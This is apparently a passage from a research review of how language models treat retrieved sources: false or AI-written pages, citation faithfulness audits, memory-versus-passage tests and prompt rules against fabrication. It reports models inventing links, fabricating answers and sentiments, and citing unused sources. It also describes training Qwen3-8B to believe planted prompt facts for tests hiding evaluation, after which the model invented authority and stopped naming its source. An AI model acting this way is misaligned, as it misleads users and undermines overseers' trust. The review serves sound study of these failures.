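| Write a summary without using the story | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

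The models did far better when a reliable source contradicted the story, so they could evidently tell the two apart. They did worst when the unreliable source was the only one, which must be common for obscure subjects. However, the scoring is strict and counts any answer as a failure when the model should have declined, apparently even "in this story, the budget is $9.5 billion".

Even when a model judged a source correctly, its answer didn't always reflect that judgement. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction is creative writing and should be treated with caution. Its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

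*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found the same gap in research agents, including Gemini Deep Research. Models consistently classified the planted documents as misleading when asked to check them, but the agents could still adopt the false conclusions in their reports. How often they did so depended on the source's authority and style. Its rank in the search results had little effect, as did adding more documents that supported the same conclusion.

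In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person or thing, for example about a date of birth, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models tended to favour government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse these preferences.

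Schuster and colleagues had models choose between two values in a short prompt, while the agents in the other study searched and wrote long reports. Still, copying a claim onto ten websites is easy, so it would be unwise to treat ten matching pages as ten independent sources.

### What search returns

Language models write a growing share of the web's text, and answer engines cite it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four of these engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They collected 26,266 different cited pages and extracted the text of 19,154. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified about 16% of those 19,154 pages as AI-generated.

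| Answer engine | Share of cited pages classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share may well be higher than 16%. In earlier trials, Pangram correctly classified all 200 samples of human writing but missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. The 16% is not an error rate, because AI-generated text can be accurate and a cited page may not have influenced the answer. But an engine may be citing what another model wrote from memory, in which case the link doesn't provide the independent evidence a reader would expect.

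Most of the AI-generated pages came from little-known sites. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of those pages. Restricting a search to those 25 sites would remove nearly all the AI-generated pages, along with about three quarters of the citations. That might suit a health service, but probably not someone researching an obscure village.

Some publishers also write pages so that answer engines will use them. People call this *generative engine optimization*, by analogy with the older practice of writing pages to rank well in search results. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands that use AI to publish "best" lists with themselves in first place.

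Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, studied which brands appeared in answers. They put 614 queries to Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen and analysed 160,860 citation records. The engines mostly relied on third-party pages and rarely cited official sites directly. Only 8.3% of the brands in the cited material appeared in the answers. The number of different sources that mentioned a brand was the best predictor of whether it appeared.

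The study by Zhen and colleagues doesn't show that planting a brand's name on many pages works, although its result makes this tempting. Well-known brands naturally appear on more pages, and the researchers did not plant any names themselves. They also work for companies with an interest in the subject. Still, the result fits worryingly well with the effect of repetition in the experiment with invented sources.

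### Training a model to rely on what it is given

If memory interferes with good evidence, one option is to train a model with very little of it. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, did this by removing names from the training text:

1. A program finds the names of people, places, organisations, products and so on, and replaces each with a placeholder. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" might become "Person74 was born in Place12". A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, and dates and numbers stay as they are.
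2. The model trains on this text in the usual way, so it learns how sentences about people and places work but hardly any facts about particular ones.
3. When someone asks a question, the program replaces the names in the question and the retrieved passages, and the model answers from those.
4. The program puts the real names back into the answer.

The models were small, with 135 million to 3 billion weights, and had at most 20 billion tokens of training text. Cohen and colleagues trained each alongside a standard model of the same design. These are the average scores for a model with 1.7 billion weights, depending on how many of the detected names they replaced:

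| Names replaced in training | Questions with a passage | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| 50% | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| 75% | 47.3 | 9.0 |
| All | 48.1 | 2.9 |
| None at first, then all in further training | 46.8 | 28.5 |

Replacing every name gave a 5-point gain with a passage but almost eliminated closed-book answers. Further training on text without names (last row) gave most of the same gain, and the model kept most of its memory. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practice at using the text provided, which doesn't require removing what the model has already learned.

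The knowledgeless models also searched more often when searching was optional. On Natural Questions, one of them called the search tool for 56% of questions, compared with 41% for its standard counterpart. Its rate of unsupported answers was 13.2%, compared with 21.5% for the standard model.

The knowledgeless model also handled messy evidence somewhat better. When Cohen and colleagues added irrelevant or misleading sentences to the passages, its score fell from 92.0 to 82.6, while the standard model's fell from 91.2 to 78.5. But those passages still contained the true evidence. The experiments did not include passages that are simply false, where the design should be a disadvantage. If a page wrongly says that Marie Curie was born in Paris, the model receives "Person74 was born in Place12", which contains no sign of the error. If the passage mentioned its publisher, the program would replace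 that name too, removing another clue.

A model can also be trained to defer to supplied text without losing its memory. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* explores this for safety tests, in which it may be useful to convince a model that nobody is testing it. The researchers put a false fact in a labelled field of the prompt and trained Qwen3-8B to produce documents that treated the fact as true, such as news stories and textbook passages. They repeated this with thousands of facts, then put new false facts in the field and asked the model ordinary questions.

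The original model acted on a new fact without attributing it to the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The original model also acted on some of the facts, but it nearly always attributed them to the prompt, so part of the increase came from the trained model no longer giving its source. In one response, the trained model invented supporting authority for the false fact and dismissed the true version as outdated. When challenged, it backed down more easily than a model fine-tuned on the fact directly, but its answers gave readers little reason to challenge it.

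A developer who trains a model to follow its documents would be wise to test whether it still names them.

### Checks on sources

Wu and colleagues used the model's confidence to settle conflicts. They generated one answer with the page and one without, and compared the average probability of the tokens in each. Probabilities run higher when there is a page to copy from, so the researchers ranked each answer's probability among answers generated the same way and kept the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4% on cases where the page or its memory was right. Cases where it wrongly followed the page fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but cases where it wrongly stuck to memory rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The method needs token probabilities, which some developers don't provide.

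With five retrieved pages instead of one, GPT-4o followed a false page 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%. But when the crucial page was correct, Claude Opus's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 84.3%, because the extra pages also made it less likely to use good evidence.

A check that needs only a prompt comes from Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* The model states the answer that the passage implies, states its own answer, and compares them. If they conflict, it identifies the claim responsible, judges whether that claim contradicts established history or science, and then gives a final answer. With altered passages, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash was:

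| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No passage | 44.7% |
| Passage with an ordinary prompt | 63.0% |
| Instruction to override the passage if it conflicts with established facts | 73.5% |
| Step-by-step comparison | 78.1% |

The model did better with the altered passages than without them, so they must still have contained a lot of useful information. A one-line instruction produced about two thirds of the improvement. The longer procedure added most when the passage contained a swapped name or a logical contradiction, and little when it contained a wrong date. It raised the accuracy of three Claude models, which started higher, by only 2.2 to 4.6 points.

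Common misconceptions are a harder test. When Chen and colleagues inserted them into the passages and used an ordinary prompt, accuracy was 15.0%. Comparing the passage with memory can't help if the model has learned the same misconception.

Simply asking a model to rate its sources seems to help very little. In a preliminary experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed the trustworthiness of the retrieved documents before rewriting its answers, and its TruthfulQA score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. This would make sense if models can already recognise bad sources but use them anyway.

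Other checks have worked better, but none is complete. Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, checks before and after the research reduced the number of false conclusions agents adopted but did not eliminate them. The paper recommends checking evidence throughout the process, because a false claim that gets into an agent's notes can affect everything it does next.

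An organisation that has already compared answers from memory with answers from hand-picked passages can extend that test to false sources by altering the answer in each passage and asking the questions again. The alterations should be small, since a tenfold overdose is too easy to reject. The organisation should count rejected false pages and rejected true pages separately. A system that rejects 90% of the false pages but also 30% of the true ones will keep giving staff last year's doses from memory when it rejects updated pages.

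## Attaching citations and checking them

A reader can check a source only if the system names it. Most systems that search put a numbered marker or a link after a sentence, but they produce these citations in different ways. Some methods make it much more likely that the cited source had nothing to do with the answer.

### Ways to attach a citation

The easiest method is to add citations after the answer is written. For example, after the model writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", a program searches for a page that supports the claim. This works with any model, and the search can look for the exact claim. But the page can't have influenced an answer already written, so Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. They say the same of systems where the model reads retrieved documents and writes without citing them, and a second search finds the citations.

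A model can also cite while it writes. The program numbers the passages in the prompt and tells the model to end each sentence with a passage number. Khan and Bhuyan, for example, required exactly one citation per sentence and told the model to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. Nothing guarantees that these citations are faithful, because the model predicts the number the same way it predicts any other token.

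Some models cite in stages. Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained for retrieval, first predicts which documents are relevant and which ones to cite. It then writes the answer twice, first without citations and then with them.

The third method is to quote first and then write. The model copies out the passages it plans to use, a program checks that each one occurs word for word in the source, and the model writes its sentences from the quotations. Wallat and colleagues consider methods that plan the evidence first more likely to be faithful than the other two, but they don't guarantee faithfulness. A model whose weights already favour "Warsaw" may pick a quotation because it contains that word, and a quotation can leave out a qualification in the sentence before it.

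Whatever the method, a system can cite minor details and leave the main claim uncited. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asked how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer, three months, had no citation, but the word "novel" had two and the title had three. A checker who looked only at whether the citations were correct could give this answer a good score, so it is better to start from the claims and check which have a source.

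### Checking that the source exists

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, doesn't support the sentence, or had no influence on the answer. Each failure needs its own test. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, points out that an ordinary list of sources often shows only whether the sources exist, and sometimes doesn't show even that.

To check that a cited source exists, someone opens the link or looks up the reference in a catalogue, then compares the title, author, publisher and date with those in the citation, because an invented title can come with a working link to a different page. This check catches broken links and the invented references that are common in answers from memory, but it doesn't show whether the page supports the sentence that cites it.

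Tools that search the web have also invented links. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of eight tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tools made up links or cited copies on other sites, even though an ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original among the first three results. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee correct citations.

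Those tools have since changed a great deal, so the test is now mainly useful as a model for a new one. Its advantage over most citation audits is that the right answer is known in advance.

Automatic checks that a cited page exists also produce false alarms. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) could fetch only 58.3% of the 396,670 different web addresses that ten models had cited. The failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites, which often block automated visitors. A person should therefore open any page that a program couldn't fetch before concluding that the model invented it.

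### Checking that it supports the sentence

For a single sentence, a person can use the test from Rashkin and colleagues and ask whether "According to this source, ..." would be a fair way to introduce it. Checking thousands of sentences requires a program. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, built one to study the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its search results:

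1. A language model splits each summary into single claims and replaces pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense by itself.
2. A program fetches the cited pages and removes menus and other clutter.
3. The language model compares each claim with the text of all the pages that the summary cites, and gives it one of five labels.

They ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them, and the program judged 98,020 claims.

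| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0% of claims. One overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, while its sources described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit. Another listed AXS as a place to buy tickets for the Coachella festival, though none of its sources mentioned this. The AXS claim may well be true. A support test finds claims that the reader can't confirm from the citations, and only some of those are false.

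The 11% includes some false alarms. The program didn't read social media pages, so it may have marked some claims as unsupported when the evidence was in a cited video. If all the claims that could have been wrongly marked this way were in fact supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Claims about the weather were also hard to check, because the cited forecasts had often changed by the time the program fetched them.

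Other features of the method make the rate too low. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, and a typical overview cited eight, so a link placed after the wrong sentence didn't count as an error, although it would frustrate a reader who clicked on it. The program also missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of overviews, so it never checked them. The labels seem reliable. Two people reviewed 100 of them and changed only two, both of which had been too generous.

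Claims about health did better than average, with 94.8% supported. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical overviews, describes the 11% figure as coming from non-medical queries. That is not quite right, because 74 of the overviews behind that figure were about health, though this is a small sample for such an important subject.

### Why audits report such different rates

Other audits of deployed systems have reported much higher rates. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 medical questions to seven models and used a program called SourceCheckup to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. The three researchers behind ClashEval also worked on this study.

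Seo and colleagues used 11,200 questions from 28 question-and-answer communities on Stack Exchange, on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. They collected answers from ten models by five companies and compared each citing sentence with the page it cited, 761,495 pairs in total. In a third audit, for the *New York Times*, the start-up Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

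| Audit | What it checked | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Single statements by GPT-4o with web search | About 30% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Whole answers by seven models | 50–90%, depending on the model |
| Seo and colleagues, 2026 | Sentences paired with the page they cite | 30.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | Single claims in AI Overviews | 11.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | Whole AI Overviews | 58.1% |
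| The Decoder, 2026 | Correct AI Overviews written with Gemini 3 | 56% |

In the rows for whole answers, one unsupported claim is usually enough for the answer to fail. An AI Overview contains about 13 claims on average. If each had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, only about $0.89^{13}$, or 22%, of overviews that long would be free of unsupported claims. The actual figure was 41.9%, so unsupported claims tend to occur in the same overviews, but more than half of the overviews still had at least one. The figures of 11% and 56% are therefore broadly consistent, although newspaper readers could easily think they contradict each other.

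The *New York Times* analysis also suggests that accuracy and support from the links can move in opposite directions. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of overviews that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct overviews that the links couldn't confirm rose from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes". In its own account, Oumi gives a similar overall figure, with unsupported facts in about half of the overviews.

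Seo and colleagues' rate of 30.6% is for single citations, so answer length can't explain why it is worse than the 11%. Their questions were harder than trending searches, and their test was stricter because each sentence had to agree with one particular page. A sentence that combines facts from two pages might fail against both. The judge was GPT-4o mini, which agreed well with human judges on samples of 200.

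The rates also varied widely among the ten models, from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst. GPT-5 had one of the higher rates, at 42.3%, but it chose an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question, only 8.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for Claude Haiku. Citations to reputable institutions are therefore no sign that those sources support the answer. Newer models have replaced both GPT-5 and Claude Haiku, and their rates may be quite different.

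Every sentence in a text can also pass a support test while the text as a whole gives a misleading picture of its sources. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three tools 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings storms to western Europe. The tools were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM, with models from mid-2026. All three found the 18 articles in which the plume was important, but they also classified as important 40% to 79% of the 84 articles that mention it only in passing. A review based on this sorting would cite real articles that contain the term, but would greatly exaggerate how much research there is on the plume. Al Kalbani and colleagues recommend treating an AI-written synthesis as a list of claims to verify instead of as a draft.

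### Changing a value to see where an answer came from

Neither of these tests shows whether the model used the source. To find out, someone has to make the passage disagree with the model's memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this as follows:

1. Give the model a question and five retrieved passages, and ask for an answer with citations.
2. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. Skip the question if it contains the number itself.
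3. Replace the number everywhere in the passages, including their titles, with a false one.
4. Ask the same question again.
5. See which number returns. The false number must have come from the passages, and the original one must have come from memory. If neither appears, the test gives no result.

In one example, the altered passages gave 1967 as the year of the first iPhone, and the model answered 29 June 1967, which is wrong but faithful to the source. In another, the passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. The model still wrote 1977 and cited three passages for it, none of which now contained that year.

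With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, 426 answers gave a clear result. The false number came back in 391 of them and the original in 35, so the share from memory was

$$\frac{35}{391 + 35} = \frac{35}{426} \approx 8.2\%.$$

The margin of error runs from 6.0% to 11.2%. The rate applies only to answers containing a number the researchers could change. About three in ten answers had no such number, and the test gave no result for roughly a fifth of the rest.

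The table gives the results for all six models, along with how often the two kinds of answer had a citation.

| Model | Answers from memory | Of these, cited | Answers from the passages, cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% | 96% |
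| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% | 98% |

The models attached citations to answers from memory about as often as to answers from the passages, so a citation didn't indicate where an answer came from. The two smallest models often left out citations altogether, apparently because they were bad at following the format.

Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, perhaps because they had learned more facts. When Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the questions without any passages, it produced the original number in 220 cases. When shown the altered passages, it still gave that number in 13.2% of those cases, compared with 2.9% of the cases where it hadn't produced the number from memory. The model therefore followed the passages most of the time, even when it could have answered from memory.

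These are small models from 2024, so the trend may not hold for today's assistants. The newer models that Jeripity Venkata tested usually adopted a false sentence from the prompt, which suggests that large models don't necessarily answer from memory at a high rate. That experiment didn't ask for citations, so it can't show whether the trend holds when today's assistants cite sources.

### How far to change the value

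The result depends heavily on how false the new number is. Abbas and colleagues varied the distance for two models:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used in the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

ClashEval found the same pattern, with models more willing to accept a plausible dose than a ridiculous one. A model that rejects a passage placing the iPhone in the nineteenth century is using good judgement, and may have read the passage carefully. The smallest change is the fairest test of whether an answer came from the passage or from memory, because the model has little reason to reject the new number. On that test, the problem is about half as common as the main results suggest, at least in these two models.

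In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number but also mentioned the number from its memory and added that the source might be wrong, which is better than choosing silently. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Without them, the model's rate of answers from memory would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%, so comparisons between two systems need to treat such answers the same way for both.

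The test is also easy to get wrong. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages' text but not their titles. A passage might then describe an event in 2029 under the title "2016 Summer Olympics", so a model that read 2016 from the title seemed to be answering from memory. Correcting this lowered the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. They noticed the mistake only because human reviewers disagreed with the automatic results.

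An organisation that already alters passages to test how its system handles false sources can use the same answers to estimate how often the system answers from memory. A low estimate means little unless the sample is fairly large. If none of 100 answers repeats the original value, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### Why support checkers don't notice

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect which answers came from memory without asking the model again. They used *entailment* models, small programs trained to judge whether one text follows from another, which are commonly used to check citations automatically. The score is the chance that such a checker rates an answer from memory as less supported than an answer from the passages, so guessing would score 50%. Four checkers, each tested on the output of all six language models, averaged 53.2%.

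Abbas and colleagues explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That explanation works well for ordinary use but doesn't fit their experiment. They had removed the original number from every passage, so the cited passage contradicted the answer in all 35 cases for Qwen2.5-7B. A checker that read the numbers correctly should have caught all 35. These checkers evidently relied more on the subject of the passage than on the year in it.

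A much simpler program that searches the cited passage for every number in the sentence would have done better here. The cited passage contained the number in the answer for 96.5% of the cited answers drawn from the passages, and for none of those drawn from memory. The search takes almost no compute and would also catch some ordinary support errors. A stronger language model might notice the contradiction too, though Abbas and colleagues didn't test one as a checker.

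With unaltered documents, however, no support checker can determine whether the model used the passage. If the passage and the answer both contain 1977, the checker will find support even if the model ignored the passage and answered from memory.

Abbas and colleagues got the best signal, which scored 79% on average, by comparing the model's probabilities for the number with and without the passages. This requires access to token probabilities, and it mostly identifies answers the model could have given from memory, whether or not it did. At its most accurate, fewer than half of the answers it flagged came from memory, so a warning label based on it would be wrong more than half the time.

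### Moving a citation with a few words

Changing a value tests where the answer came from. A related test leaves the facts alone and checks whether the citation follows the evidence. Wallat and colleagues took a few words from an answer by Command R+ and added them to a document the model hadn't cited for that statement. When they asked again, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if it was a random one and in 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited.

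Khan and Bhuyan repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

They also measured how often the model cites a document when nobody has added anything to it, and subtracted this from the result:

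$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words added}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{no words added}).$$

The subtraction matters most for documents that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model cited all of these somewhere in its answer without the added words, and 79–90% of them with the added words. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for documents of this kind without this comparison, so their figure is hard to interpret.

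For relevant documents that the model had not cited, the effect was 14.0% and 14.8% on two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, or about one citation in seven. It was 9.1% on a third set and 2.9% on questions about other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. This isn't surprising, since the reward didn't depend on the citations.

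Khan and Bhuyan concede a more benign explanation. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that has to answer from the passages can find its sentence there, so by citing the summary it is in a sense following instructions. The test is better evidence that the model matches wording than that it answered from memory. A model could take the answer from Ledger's article and still attach the wrong citation number afterwards.

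### Citing and answering inside a model

*How Do LLMs Cite?* looks for the cause of such errors inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss asked the model each question twice, once with a document that answers it and once with an unrelated one. For example, the question about the capital of Uganda came with the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" in one of its two runs. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence.

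The process they found has roughly three stages. Early in the model, the representation of "Uganda" in the question gains a signal if the same name appears in the document. Components in the middle layers pass this signal on. A citation requires several of them to do so together, which makes citations easy to prevent and hard to cause. Later components then raise the probability of the citation's opening bracket.

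If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the activity at the answer, "Kampala", should have been crucial, but the answer wasn't among the most important places. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can be a separate process that runs alongside answering and relies on shortcuts such as matching names. They could also adjust citing with little effect on the answers. Strengthening the components they had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones.

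This would explain why a document about Berlin's nightlife can be cited as the source for Germany's capital. But the experiment is limited because the unrelated documents were about other things. Checking for the name "Uganda" was enough to tell the two kinds apart, and even a careful reader would begin with that check. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would have been a harder test. Van Dort and Heuss also studied only one model and didn't trace how it produces the answer, so they can't show how much the two processes overlap.

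### When an unused citation does harm

If a reader opens the cited page and finds Marie Curie's birthplace there, it doesn't matter that the model answered from memory. The citation is worth less to a reader who doesn't open the page, particularly if the system searched for the source after writing the answer. Such a search often finds support for false claims too, because almost any popular myth is repeated somewhere on the web. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions from memory and get 800 right. If the system finds a supporting page for 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, it will cite sources for 760 right answers and 120 wrong ones. About 86% of the cited answers are right, compared with 80% of all the answers. Every one of those citations would pass a test of whether the page supports the answer, but they add much less assurance than most readers would expect.

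Citing while writing should reduce this problem, because the model can cite only passages that the system retrieved for the question. If those passages contradict the model's memory, a reader can at least find the disagreement.

Citations that the system didn't use to produce its answer do more harm when documents change, as a hospital's dosage guidelines do. If the system keeps giving the old dose after an update, the citation no longer supports it, and anyone who opens the current page can see the mismatch. An organisation that can't test its system with altered values can at least repeat the support check whenever its documents change, using a checker that compares numbers.

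## Telling a model to state only facts or to give references

The easiest way to try to stop a model from making things up is to tell it not to. The wording of the instruction matters less than whether the model has the information it needs to follow it.

| Instruction | Example | What the model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | "State only facts. Don't make anything up." | A sign of which of its own answers are wrong |
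| Supplied text only | "Answer only from this guideline. If the answer isn't there, tell me." | The guideline, which is in front of it |
| Warning about the question | "Some details in this case may be wrong." | Enough information about the subject to spot the wrong detail |
| Demand for references | "Support each claim with a published paper." | Exact details of real papers that support the claims |

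### Bare warnings

A warning to state only facts gives a model no new information. It can make the model more likely to decline, but this helps only if it mostly declines questions it would have got wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions from memory and gets 700 right. If a warning makes the model decline a fifth of the questions at random, it gives 60 fewer wrong answers and 140 fewer right ones, and 30% of its remaining answers are still wrong. If the model instead declines half of the questions it would have got wrong and a tenth of the others, it gives 630 right answers and 150 wrong ones, so only 19% are wrong. Counting only wrong answers would make both warnings look successful.

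DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai after being told to answer only if it knew. Telling a model that its training had included something false also did little to dislodge implanted facts. Both results are weak evidence about current assistants, and there are few controlled tests of a warning alone on 2026 models.

Models find it particularly hard to tell from memory that something doesn't exist. For example, a user may ask a code assistant for a made-up package (ready-made software that other programs can use). *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models and found a fabrication rate of 94% on prompts about nonexistent JavaScript packages and 87% on similar prompts for the language Rust. If a package name wasn't in a model's training data, the package could be obscure or nonexistent, and the instruction "don't make anything up" doesn't help the model decide which.

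A model can also follow a rule to state only facts and still mislead the reader. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told a model to argue for conspiracy theories, and in one experiment they also required it to use accurate information. With that requirement, the model complied with the request to argue for the conspiracy in 85.2% of cases, noticeably less often than without it, and its arguments were less persuasive. But they still increased people's belief in the conspiracies somewhat. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that would have explained them. Someone who asks an honest question isn't requesting a misleading argument, but checking each sentence for truth wouldn't catch this kind of omission.

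### Answering only from a document

A supplied document makes the task much easier, because the model can compare the question with the text instead of judging what its weights contain. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested this with an invented world of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated all the names and facts without a language model, so no model could have learned them in training. Each entry had a fixed set of details, such as a guild's founding year, headquarters and number of members.

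Eliav gave five models between about 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of this text and asked them for facts the text didn't state. None of their 5,760 answers contained an invented fact. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models.

The result is impressive, but the task was easier than ordinary work often is. The models had no memory of these places that could conflict with the text, and a missing detail is easier to notice when every entry has the same layout. The 5,760 answers came from at most 120 different questions, since Eliav repeated each one across models, text formats and attempts. The experiment didn't compare prompts with and without a rule against inventing, so it can't show that such a rule caused the zero result.

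The zero may also partly reflect a general reluctance to answer, because declining was always the right response to these questions. The models also showed this reluctance on another type of question in Eliav's tests, which stated a false figure and asked for confirmation, for example that a star was 500 thousand kilometres wide when the text gave 412 thousand. The models rarely agreed with the false figure, but as the text grew longer they increasingly declined to answer instead of correcting it. Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% with the shortest text to 89.6% at about 128,000 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 5's reached 78.8% at about 512,000.

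The same thing happened with facts in the text. With the longest text in one format, Claude Sonnet 5 answered two thirds of such questions correctly. Three quarters of its failures were replies that it had insufficient information, so it declined about a quarter of the questions it could have answered. A company that counted only invented answers would see a perfect record and might not notice how often the system was unhelpful.

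Other models invent facts about documents they are given. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on documents that a program generated from a database. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, and others were about details that a particular document left out. With 32,000 tokens of text, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could take that much text exceeded 10%.

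Roig's models were mostly older than Eliav's, which may explain part of the difference, and the documents and questions differed too. A model's skill at finding facts is a poor guide to how often it invents answers. One large Qwen3 model was right on about 90% of all questions at 32,000 tokens, yet it invented answers to more than 20% of the questions that had none. A test of a document system should therefore include questions whose answers are missing, with texts as long as those the system will use.

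### When a form demands an answer

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested models with and without an instruction against guessing. The models received a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people were reacting. Any description of the crowd's mood was therefore a fabrication. Usman then told the models not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no reaction data. When the models answered in ordinary prose, this rule reduced the fabrication rate from 39% to 4%.

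This rule is much more specific than "state only facts". It names what the model must not invent, and the model can detect that the replies are missing, so it has the information it needs to follow the rule.

The rule often stopped working when the model had to put its answer into a form. Companies commonly ask a model to fill in set fields so that another program can read the result. Usman's form required a sentiment from a fixed list, several themes and a representative quote. With this form, the rule made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, which fabricated every time with or without it. The fabrication rate of Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, fell from 100% to zero with the rule. Each model had only ten trials with the rule, so one that fabricated every time could have a true rate as low as about 70%, which would still mean that it usually broke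 the rule.

Without the rule, the same input gave these fabrication rates:

| Model | Prose | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 92% | 98% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 could evidently detect that the replies were missing. In a second test, it received a customer support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, it chose a mood for the customer, such as "frustrated", from a fixed list that had no option for saying the mood was unknown. But in the quote box, where it could write its own answer, it wrote that no quote was available.

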